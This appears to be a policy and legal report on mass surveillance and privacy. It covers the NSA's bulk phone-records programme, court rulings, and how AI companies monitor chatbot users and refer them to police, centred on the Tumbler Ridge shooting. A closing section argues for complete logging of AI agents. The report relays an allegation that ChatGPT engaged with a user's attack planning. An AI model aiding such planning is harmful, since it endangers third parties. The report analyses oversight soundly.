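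Penney's study examined 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate the subjects from 1 to 5. The average rating was only 1.95 for how likely they were to get in trouble for reading about the subjects, but 2.62 for how likely they would be to avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring people online.

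Average monthly views of the articles fell by about 19% after the leaks, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Penney then fitted trend lines to the months before and after June 2013. He excluded the article on Hamas from most of the analysis because two wars in Gaza had greatly increased its views. Views of the other 47 articles immediately dropped by just under 25%, and their trend changed from rising to falling.

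Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that month, so Penney compared several groups of articles:

| Group | Immediate change in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 of the most sensitive terrorism articles | −26% |
| 23 articles on domestic security | −19% |
| 34 articles on infrastructure | −2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

The fall in traffic to the domestic security articles is awkward for Penney's theory, since people had little reason to fear reading them. Penney calls this fall statistically insignificant, but he reports a p-value of 0.010, which is normally significant. When he corrects for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last, the falls become 25% for the terrorism articles and 7% for the domestic security articles, and the second is no longer significant. The extra fall for terrorism articles is 18 percentage points with the correction and 7 without it.

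The fall could also have other explanations. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, in which case part of the fall was a return to normal. Penney had only 32 monthly totals and no true control group. He could not tell which countries the readers were in, or whether they read the same material elsewhere.

The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff used an experiment to avoid some of these problems. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), some of her 255 participants saw a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. All the participants then said how willing they would be to respond to an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they thought surveillance was justified and felt their views were in the minority. They were predicting their behaviour, though,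 and might have acted differently on Facebook.

In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Tucker concludes from research of this kind that mass digital surveillance has a meaningful chilling effect. The evidence supports some effect in the year or so after the leaks, but doesn't establish how large it was or whether it lasted.

These studies also measure what people believed about surveillance, which may differ from what the government was doing. PRISM, the programme at the centre of the news coverage, collected data from specified accounts under Section 702, a foreign intelligence law. Early reports described it as direct access to technology companies' servers, so people may have been reacting to a greater capability than the NSA had. The argument from chilling effects gives no reason to object to a perfectly secret database, because people don't change their behaviour in response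 to a capability they don't know about. The republican argument still applies to such a database, because a slave is at his master's mercy even if he doesn't realise it.

### The case that nobody is harmed until someone looks

In 2005 Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued that machines could not invade privacy by collecting and processing data, since "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought automated sifting protected people because it kept most private data away from intelligence officers. *The Case for Privacy Optimism* (2020), by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, argued more generally that AI could let institutions answer the questions they need answered while their staff see less of anyone's private life.

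The alternative to an automated search is often a human investigation, which can be very intrusive. In *Geofence Warrants Are the Future (and That's a Good Thing)*, Bambauer notes that the detective in *Chatrie* followed two false leads before turning to Google: a man whose ex-girlfriend wrongly said he was the robber, and someone with the same kind of car as the getaway vehicle. Bambauer suspects that these two people suffered more anxiety and loss of privacy than the 18 innocent users for whom the police obtained one hour of location data without names. That is plausible for step 1, but less so for the nine users whose movements the police followed at step 2.

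Stored records can also help innocent people. In 2018 police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested Jorge Molina for murder, partly because of Google location data, and held him for nearly a week. A friend said she had been with Molina at his home around the time of the shooting, and supplied text messages and Uber receipts to support the alibi. Without the location data, Molina might never have needed an alibi, so his case also shows the danger of keeping records.

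Posner and Garfinkel are right that a person who reads a file usually intrudes more than software that checks it and finds nothing. But their argument covers only one way a large store of records can hurt people. William Rehnquist, later a conservative chief justice, wrote in 1974 that customers of a bar would be justifiably uneasy if the government took down their names for future reference. He added that most people would object to a dossier on every citizen even if the government had the staff to compile one. Desai quotes these remarks in arguing that surveillance threatens people's freedom to meet and associate. Software that merely files the names would cause the same unease, because the customers worry about what someone may do with the list later.

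Some evidence suggests that governments turn records to new uses. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including American licence-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. They found many of the same features enabling authoritarian practices under both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. One shared feature was the use of centralised administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment. They had expected the features to vary greatly between types of government. Because they chose systems that they could already classify as surveillance, predictive policing or information control, their study can show how a central database contributes to abuse, but not how often this happens.

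### A filter that works too well

Bambauer accepts most of the case for filters but still sees a serious danger in them. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* describes a search that starts from a crime, names someone only when the evidence against them reaches a high threshold, and withholds irrelevant details. DNA matching can work this way. Such a search may improve privacy and help solve more crimes, because police no longer need to question people who merely look suspicious. She thinks banning these methods outright would be irresponsible.

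She objects that they could detect almost everything. Justice William Brennan raised a version of this worry in his dissent in *Jacobsen*, where he imagined police driving through a neighbourhood with a device that revealed every house containing cocaine. Because the device would reveal nothing else, a rule that protected only privacy would provide little basis for objecting to it.

In Bambauer's account, American criminal law rests on an unspoken compromise. Legislatures have made many things criminal, punishments are harsh, and police and prosecutors choose which cases to pursue. People put up with this because the authorities never learn about most offences. Near-perfect detection would end the compromise, because either the state would punish nearly everyone, or officials would decide whom to spare and anyone who annoyed them would have reason to worry.

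Better detection makes a law harsher in practice without anyone voting to change it. Suppose the fine for speeding is $300 and police catch one instance in 1,000. A driver then pays an average of 30 cents each time they speed. If software caught every instance, the average would rise to $300.

Chatbot records would suit this kind of enforcement, since people tell chatbots about unpaid taxes, pirated films and drugs they have tried. A filter could pick out everyone who had admitted to one minor offence, with no false matches and while revealing nothing else about them. The filter would pass most privacy tests, and the authorities would have a list of people they could prosecute whenever it was convenient.

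Bambauer proposes two constitutional rules. A search with a filtered dragnet would be reasonable only if officials used it evenhandedly, without singling out a neighbourhood or political group. A resulting arrest would be reasonable only if the conduct was bad enough to deserve arrest and imprisonment. She is less interested in reversing the third-party doctrine than in revisiting Supreme Court decisions that let police arrest people for trivial offences and choose their targets with little supervision.

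Roadside checkpoints illustrate what evenhandedness could mean. In *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), the Supreme Court upheld a checkpoint where police stopped every driver at the scene of a fatal hit-and-run, about a week after it happened, to ask for information. Bambauer notes that police have little control over who arrives at a checkpoint, so they can't easily use one to harass a particular person. For geofences, she also suggests limiting the number of devices, using every available fact to narrow the search, and reserving the method for fairly serious crimes. She would consider requiring something like a warrant before police learn anyone's name.

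Bambauer recognises that the constitutional proposal has a timing problem. If legislatures cut penalties before detection improves, she expects more crime and a political backlash. If detection improves first, police will be able to enforce today's laws against far more people than before. She wants the courts to make both changes together because she thinks no legislature could, and she calls the plan "almost embarrassingly" ambitious. Judges would have to decide which crimes deserve prison, a choice they have usually left to legislatures, and police can adopt a new filter without waiting for that decision.

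### The NSA's telephone records

From 2006 to 2015, secret court orders required certain American phone companies to give the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The orders relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised investigation, such as one into terrorism. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts needed the whole set to find the few that mattered.

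The rules for querying the records were much stricter. An analyst had to start from a particular phone number, and one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that it was linked to a listed terrorist group. The NSA used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012. Each query therefore began with a specific target, but it ran on records the agency had collected from millions of people without suspecting them.

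The results were not narrow either. Analysts could look at everyone in contact with the starting number, then at those people's contacts, and then at the contacts of those contacts. If each number leads to *k* new ones, three steps reach *k* + *k*² + *k*³ numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, used 75 contacts as an example in a 2014 report:

| Step | New numbers reached | Running total |
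|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 5,625 | 5,700 |
| 3 | 421,875 | 427,575 |

Real totals would differ because friends share many contacts, which reduces the number of new ones, while a busy pizza restaurant could add thousands. NSA technicians removed some of these high-volume numbers. Still, officials had to suspect only the first number. When President Barack Obama cut the limit to two steps in January 2014, the reach in this example fell by a factor of 75.

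The suspicion rule applied to searches of the first database, but the NSA copied the results into another, the "corporate store", which analysts could search without suspecting anyone. The board calculated that queries from 300 starting numbers a year could add records involving more than 120 million phone numbers to the corporate store.

The NSA also broke the suspicion rule for years. It automatically compared each day's new records with an "alert list" of phone numbers. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that had authorised the programme, that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the required standard. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". The NSA blamed internal misunderstandings, and its mistakes do not prove that anyone meant to spy on innocent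 people, but they weaken the argument that a capability is harmless as long as good rules govern its use.

The oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. A separate review group that Obama appointed advised the government not to store the records itself. Its reason, quoted by Desai, was to "reduce the risk, both actual and perceived, of government abuse".

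### American and European rulings on bulk collection

Two federal trial judges reached opposite conclusions about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, eleven days apart, in December 2013. Richard Leon, in Washington, thought it was probably unconstitutional. William Pauley, in New York, upheld it, relying on the Supreme Court's 1979 ruling about dialled numbers.

The American Civil Liberties Union appealed against Pauley's decision. The government argued that the group had suffered no injury unless someone reviewed its records. In May 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed and held that the group could sue over the collection and storage of its records. It also ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, since records are not "relevant" to an investigation merely because they might prove useful one day. It did not decide whether the programme was constitutional.

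Three months later the D.C. Circuit lifted Leon's order against the NSA, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the agency had probably collected their records. The two decisions suggest that Americans can challenge bulk collection without proving that anyone looked at their data, but must first show that their records are in the database, which few people could do without a leak like Snowden's.

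Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request them using a specific term, such as a phone number, and could go no further than two steps of contact from it. This removed the agency's ability to search everyone's calls on its own computers. In 2017 the NSA still received about 534 million call records, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting the records it had collected since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no authority to receive. It later shut down the replacement programme.

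The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to judge a capability directly. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it ruled on a complaint from a man who could not prove that anyone had intercepted his calls. Russian law required phone operators to install equipment that gave the security services direct access to all mobile communications. The court found a violation of the right to privacy, partly because such a system was particularly open to abuse.

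In *Big Brother Watch*, the court accepted bulk interception in principle but required safeguards from the initial interception to the final use of the material. It found three fundamental deficiencies in the UK regime: interception lacked independent authorisation, warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and terms linked to identifiable individuals needed no prior internal approval. The court also refused to assume that data about communications, such as who contacted whom, was less revealing than their content. Judge Pauley, by contrast, had upheld the NSA programme by relying on a ruling that gave such data no constitutional protection.

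On paper, the NSA's telephone programme had most of the safeguards that the court found missing in Britain. Judges renewed it about every 90 days, their orders specified what kinds of phone number analysts could use, and designated officials had to approve each number. While these rules were in force, nearly 16,000 numbers on the alert list did not meet the required standard.

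## How AI companies monitor their users

The NSA's failures came to light partly because the agency had to answer to a court. AI companies mostly write their own rules for monitoring users and decide for themselves whether they have followed them. In April 2026, OpenAI described how it handles possible violence, eleven weeks after a user it had banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

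### From everyone's chats to a few referrals

Each stage of OpenAI's process has a different place on the scale from general to targeted:

| Stage | Whom it reaches | What sets the limits | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | ChatGPT users in general | What the software looks for | General |
| Human review | People whom the software flags | The flag and its context | Targeted at a person, open-ended about content |
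| Deeper investigation | A limited subset of cases | Structured risk criteria | Targeted |
| Ban | The user, including other accounts | OpenAI's usage policies | Targeted |
| Referral | Users who seem dangerous to others | Imminent and credible risk | Targeted |

Reviewers can dismiss a flag, act on a breach of the rules or escalate the case. OpenAI restricts their access to user information and requires them to keep it confidential. But the April statement sets no limit on how far back they can look in a user's history. The warrant against John Entick had a similar fault, since it named one man but covered all his papers.

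To catch a banned user who comes back, software has to compare new accounts with the banned one. This search has a specific target but runs on everyone who signs up, much as Google checked every Location History account for phones near the credit union.

OpenAI is also automating some of its responses to users. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A pause applies the software's judgment to the person rather than to a single conversation. Another system estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18 and keeps checking for new signals. Adults it mistakes for teenagers have to confirm their age through an outside company.

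Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI reserves the right to monitor paid corporate accounts for safety, but that the terms of such plans largely keep AI companies from seeing the content. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through these accounts. A threat assessment specialist told the magazine about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of which concerned possible violence at work. OpenAI's dragnet therefore largely excludes these users because their employers pay for privacy, not because they are less dangerous.

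### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told a Canadian minister that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral to police.

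On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had been using a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting banned users who return had failed to catch.

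The ban may even have made her harder to monitor, because it ended her use of the only account OpenAI's reviewers knew about and she continued on another. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the company seemed to be limiting its own risk by cutting ties with her.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs suing it dispute who made the decision in June 2025. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September by people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said that the executive blamed in the complaints was not involved. The court has not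 ruled on these claims. If they are true, the people trained to assess threats did not have the final say on whether to report this one to the police.

OpenAI has since loosened its rule for referring cases to law enforcement. In August 2025, its published policy was that it might refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The current criteria allow a referral even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that if the company found the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account under these criteria.

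She also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts several months before her letter of 26 February, so the work probably started before the shooting. She did not mention in the letter applying the new criteria to accounts the company had already banned. Doing so might have brought Van Rootselaar's first account to the attention of the police. It would also have meant searching old conversations again under a broader rule, which a company can do only if it has kept them. Abdalla notes that participants in the November discussion of government demands saw a trade-off between keeping data, which helps safety work, and deleting it, which protects privacy.

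Requiring a stated target, means and timing is rather like requiring particularity in a warrant. A reviewer can check whether the text contains them, and a second reviewer would probably agree. Deciding whether someone poses a "potential risk" requires a judgment about the person, which leaves more to the reviewer's discretion. OpenAI's use of behavioural experts and structured criteria may make these judgments more consistent, but the company has not published the criteria.

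OpenAI's own defence illustrates a weakness in the older approach. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports the company's argument that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any of the plaintiffs. A rule that required a named target could have missed all of them. The plaintiffs, however, allege that ChatGPT's last message came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". If so, almost any rule would have caught that conversation, but nobody at OpenAI was reviewing the account.

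OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. But these refusals did not lead the company to the second account before the attack.

A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The police had visited Van Rootselaar's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point had taken guns from the house and later returned them. (She used other guns in the attack.) OpenAI knew about the conversations. Together, the police's information and OpenAI's would have been more alarming than either was alone, which makes this case the most favourable example of aggregation in AI monitoring.

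### What 200 referrals can show

OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026. The figure comes from a company post of 30 October, which Rijo (2026) examines in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion queries a day in the spring. At that rate, OpenAI made about one referral, the last stage of its monitoring process, for every billion queries.

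A small number of referrals can still be badly chosen. Suppose two companies each refer 200 users, and each has 200 users who are planning an attack. The first company refers 150 of those dangerous users, so three-quarters of its referrals are correct and it catches three-quarters of the people planning attacks. The second refers only 10 of them, so both figures are one in 20. Both companies could truthfully announce 200 referrals, so the total alone doesn't show how well either one chose them.

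No one can tell from OpenAI's post which of these it resembles. As Rijo points out, the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. For privacy, the most useful missing number is how many people's conversations staff read to find the 200. That number could be very large even if the software rarely makes a mistake, as the calculation of false flags showed.

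OpenAI could collect outcomes fairly easily if the police reported back, though an arrest does not prove that someone would have carried out an attack. Missed cases are much harder to count. OpenAI could have staff read a random sample of conversations that its filter had not flagged, but if one conversation in a million were dangerous, they would have to read about a million to find one. This would invade more people's privacy than the filter does. A better method is to look back at the accounts of people who later committed violence, as OpenAI had to do after Tumbler Ridge.

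To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to a report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities said he had spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI supplied the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

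Those dates put the arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began. The referral may well have saved a child's life, but it isn't one of the 200. The lawyer's complaint also deserves an answer, because someone reading only the prompts cannot tell whether the user introduced an idea or was responding to the chatbot's suggestion.

Rijo reports that OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. The company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

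### What governments ask for

Governments also request records themselves, and OpenAI publishes better figures on these requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the figures for early 2026, and a separate OpenAI report gives those for late 2025. Content requests are for what users and the chatbot wrote, and non-content requests are for other account information.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
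|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

In late 2025, each successful content request to OpenAI produced records from 1.4 accounts on average, so most were probably targeted queries, although one broad request among many narrow ones could still leave the average low. OpenAI refused or failed to answer nine of the ten emergency requests, in which officials ask for data without a court order because someone's life may be in danger.

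OpenAI received 146 content requests in early 2026, an average of 73 a quarter, compared with more than 200 referrals it made in the third quarter. The periods differ, and a referral may contain less than a full conversation. Still, when OpenAI gives the police information about a user's chats, it seems more likely to be volunteering it than responding to a warrant. The strictest rules in OpenAI's policies, including the requirement that a request specify an account and time period, apply only when the government asks for information.

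### Whether companies should refer more

Mother Jones interviewed five leaders in threat assessment, the practice of judging whether a troubled person is likely to become violent and deciding how to intervene. Specialists who argue for wider referral note that in many mass shootings, a relative, a teacher and a colleague had each noticed something, but nobody had combined what they knew. Members of the public can see a worrying social media post and report it. Usually only the AI company can see a conversation with a chatbot, so if the company doesn't report it, nobody else will.

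Andrea Ringrose, who works in threat assessment in Vancouver, adds that in minutes, chatbots can help a vulnerable person assemble a plan they could not have produced alone, which gives other people less time to notice. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats instead of regulating themselves.

Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, replies that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police often respond badly to reports. OpenAI has given a similar reason for caution, saying that an unnecessary police visit can distress a user and their family. Such a visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI did not refer users to the police if they threatened only to harm themselves, because conversations with ChatGPT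 are so private.

A looser referral rule also lets the police learn things they could not have obtained a warrant for, because a warrant requires probable cause and a company can report someone on much weaker grounds. People who know this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people who would have taken its advice to see a doctor.

The specialists' argument best supports referring a person to a trained team that gathers more information before anyone visits them. This would reduce the harm from false alarms, but it would also intrude on the person's privacy, because the team would extend the search to their school, work and medical history. Such a referral would be easier to justify if the company had to give specific reasons for each report and delete the file when the concern proved unfounded.

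The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may decide whether American companies have any legal duty to report. In early December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argues that it does not have the special duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court established that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient told his psychologist he meant to kill a young woman and later killed her. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned.

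A therapist has a professional relationship with the one patient in the room, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. That difference favours OpenAI in general, but it helps less with an account that OpenAI's own staff had read and debated. It is hard to decide what should create a duty to report. If only actual knowledge does, a company can reduce its liability by scanning less. If the ability to find out is enough, every company will have to scan as much as it can. Under either rule, a company that is liable for missed attacks but not for mistaken reports has a reason to report too many people.

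German wants AI companies to be liable too, but for a different reason. He thinks a company whose product encourages people to do harm has taken part in that harm. Liability on that basis would push companies to change what their chatbots say, without rewarding them for sending more names to the police.

British Columbia is seeking damages and, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports, a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. An American judge could then set the rule for referring such conversations. A hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is due on 11 February 2027.

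### What other companies publish

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also combines automated detection with reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The most detailed figures concern child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports based on hash matches, which identify known files, 2,018 based on a classifier that looks for previously unknown material, and 193 about other conduct such as grooming. About 85% of the reports therefore came from hash matching, the more narrowly defined method.

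Anthropic also publishes the results of appeals. In the first half of 2025, users appealed about 35,000 bans, and the company reversed about 1,000, or 3%. These figures are some evidence about mistaken bans, but 3% is not an error rate, because many wrongly banned users may not have appealed and some who deserved their bans probably did. OpenAI has published no comparable figures for its referrals.

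Anthropic's usage policy, which ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities* reproduces in part, commits the company to reporting child sexual abuse material and attempts to entice or coerce a minor. The company seems to have given itself more discretion over other dangers. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a brief news item, describes a policy change for personal accounts from July. Anthropic had required a formal legal demand before sharing data with law enforcement, but may now share a user's information and conversations on a "good faith belief". A rule of this kind sets out when the company may report users, without specifying which of those cases it will report.

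Google's general policy on government requests similarly allows the company to give an agency information if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. The policy covers Google's services as a whole and does not explain how staff should judge a conversation with Gemini, its chatbot. Google has also told Gemini users that human reviewers read some conversations to improve the product. This review does not require any suspicion of the user, and Google says it may keep the reviewed conversations for up to three years even if the user deletes them.

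In its rules for Facebook and Instagram, Meta promises to work with law enforcement when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Meta wrote those rules mainly for posts, and people behave differently in what feels like a private conversation. None of these three companies appears to have published a threshold for reporting violent chatbot conversations on its own initiative. OpenAI's threshold of "imminent and credible risk" is vague, but critics can hold the company to it.

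### When a private scan becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment restricts a company's scan only if the company is acting as an instrument of the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the Amendment to drug tests by private railways, including tests that federal rules allowed but did not require. The government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made plain that it wanted the results. Lower courts often ask whether officials knew of and accepted a private search, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had its own reasons.

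AI companies have many reasons of their own to scan chats, including protecting their reputations and avoiding lawsuits. American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, but expressly does not require them to look for it. Courts have relied on this distinction in treating such scans as private searches. If Congress ordered companies to scan every chat for threats, defendants would have a good argument that the scan was a warrantless government search. Proposals for mandatory reporting therefore have to distinguish a duty to report what staff already know from a duty to search for it.

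Under the *private search doctrine*, the police may look again at what a private party has already seen in a search. In *Jacobsen*, the case about testing white powder, employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package and found the powder before calling federal agents. The Supreme Court allowed the agents to repeat that inspection without a warrant because they learned nothing the employees didn't already know. The police need a warrant to go further than the private party did.

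What a company has "seen" is less obvious when software does the scanning. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email to a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email unopened to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. An NCMEC analyst opened the email and looked at all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, held that NCMEC was part of the government, or at least its agent, and that it had searched more than AOL had, because the email and the other three attachments might have contained something private.

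In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched all four images in an email to identical images that Google employees had previously viewed elsewhere. No employee had opened the files in the email. A police officer opened them without a warrant, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment. The Second Circuit took the same view in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Miller* (2020), reasoning that a hash match makes it virtually certain that a file is the same as one an employee has already seen.

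*Miller*'s reasoning would be hard to extend to most flagged chats, because an officer who opened one would learn much more than the flag had revealed. It would also be hard to extend to files flagged by Anthropic's classifier for unknown abuse material, since no employee can have seen an identical file before.

If an employee has read the conversation, however, the police can probably read it without a warrant too, though not the rest of the account. Human review therefore protects users from mistaken reports but also increases what the police may read without a warrant. To avoid that increase, a company could have staff check each flag but report only the account and the reason for concern, leaving the police to seek a warrant for the text.

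### What *Chatrie* suggests about chats

These limits protect chatbot users only if those users have a constitutional privacy interest in conversations that a company holds. The majority's reasoning in *Chatrie* suggests that they do, but the Court did not decide the question, and Justice Alito's dissent shows that it would be contested.

Even a broad reading of *Chatrie* would not require a warrant for OpenAI's referrals, because the police in that case demanded the records from Google. A company that volunteers a conversation for its own reasons is still a private party. The ruling could therefore protect users against police requests without affecting the larger volume of information that companies send by choice.

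The main statutory limit on such disclosures is also in doubt. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids certain providers to disclose the contents of users' communications, with exceptions for emergencies and some other cases. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her finding concerned one company's argument for keeping documents secret, and another court could disagree if it heard a better argument. If the Act does not cover chatbots, users would depend much more on company policies, such as OpenAI's promise to disclose data to governments only under valid legal process or in an emergency.

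Canadian law is unsettled too. In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, Lee (2026), a lawyer in British Columbia, sees a strong argument that the Canadian constitution protects conversations with a chatbot, because the Supreme Court of Canada has recognised privacy in text messages on another person's phone and in IP addresses. If so, the police would usually need a judge's order to obtain the conversations. Lee knows of no Canadian appeal court that has squarely decided the question.

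### Logs that outlive their purpose

Once a company keeps conversations, people unconnected with its safety work can ask courts for them. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days.

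The order, issued in a dispute over newspaper articles, required OpenAI to preserve the conversations of most ordinary ChatGPT users, none of whom was a party to the case. It exempted some business customers. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. The duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025, after about four months, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The order increased what anyone with legal authority could demand from the company, even if no one searched the saved conversations.

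The news organisations then asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from the logs, and OpenAI proposed 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search the 20 million and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to remove information that identified users and produce the whole sample. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

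It was sensible to want the irrelevant conversations, because the parties cannot show how often ChatGPT copies articles without knowing how often it does not. Similarly, judging OpenAI's 200 referrals requires knowing how many conversations it scanned. But the order was also a dragnet in this report's sense, because it took in a huge number of conversations without grounds for suspecting the people who had them. Removing names gives those people limited protection, as the re-identification of Anthropic's interviews showed. Stein distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had submitted their messages voluntarily. Six months later, the majority in *Chatrie* was much less willing to draw conclusions from that kind of choice, though it was deciding a constitutional question about the police.

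The Tumbler Ridge conversations will reach a wider audience. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI later asked Judge Corley to keep the logs sealed, citing the RCMP's investigation and the province's privacy law. She noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered the logs released on 8 December, with narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives held back.

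## Monitoring AI agents and computing power

The Tumbler Ridge logs record what one person typed and what a chatbot answered. An AI agent's log covers more, because the agent also opens files, sends messages and buys things. But the log records what software did, and courts developed the particularity requirement to protect people. A company could therefore argue that it needs no specific reason to examine everything its agents do.

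### The case for watching everything

A company that waited for grounds to suspect a particular agent would often start looking too late. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, warn that an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human notices. It may also start further agents to do parts of a task, and each of those can fail in its own way. A hiring agent with a slight bias, by contrast, might look fine for years, until someone compared all the people it had hired.

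Faults may also be rare. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and makes one serious mistake per million actions makes a mistake about once every 100 days. Staff who checked a random 1% of its actions would catch one about every 27 years. Sampling works better for a company running a million such agents, because a 1% sample would find about 100 mistakes a day, enough to reveal a common defect. It would still miss 99% of the mistakes, and any one of them could empty a bank account.

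Complete records are also easy to make. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activity automatically, which is impossible with a human assistant. An employee might reasonably resent a supervisor who kept every draft and passing thought, but it is not settled that software has any claim to object.

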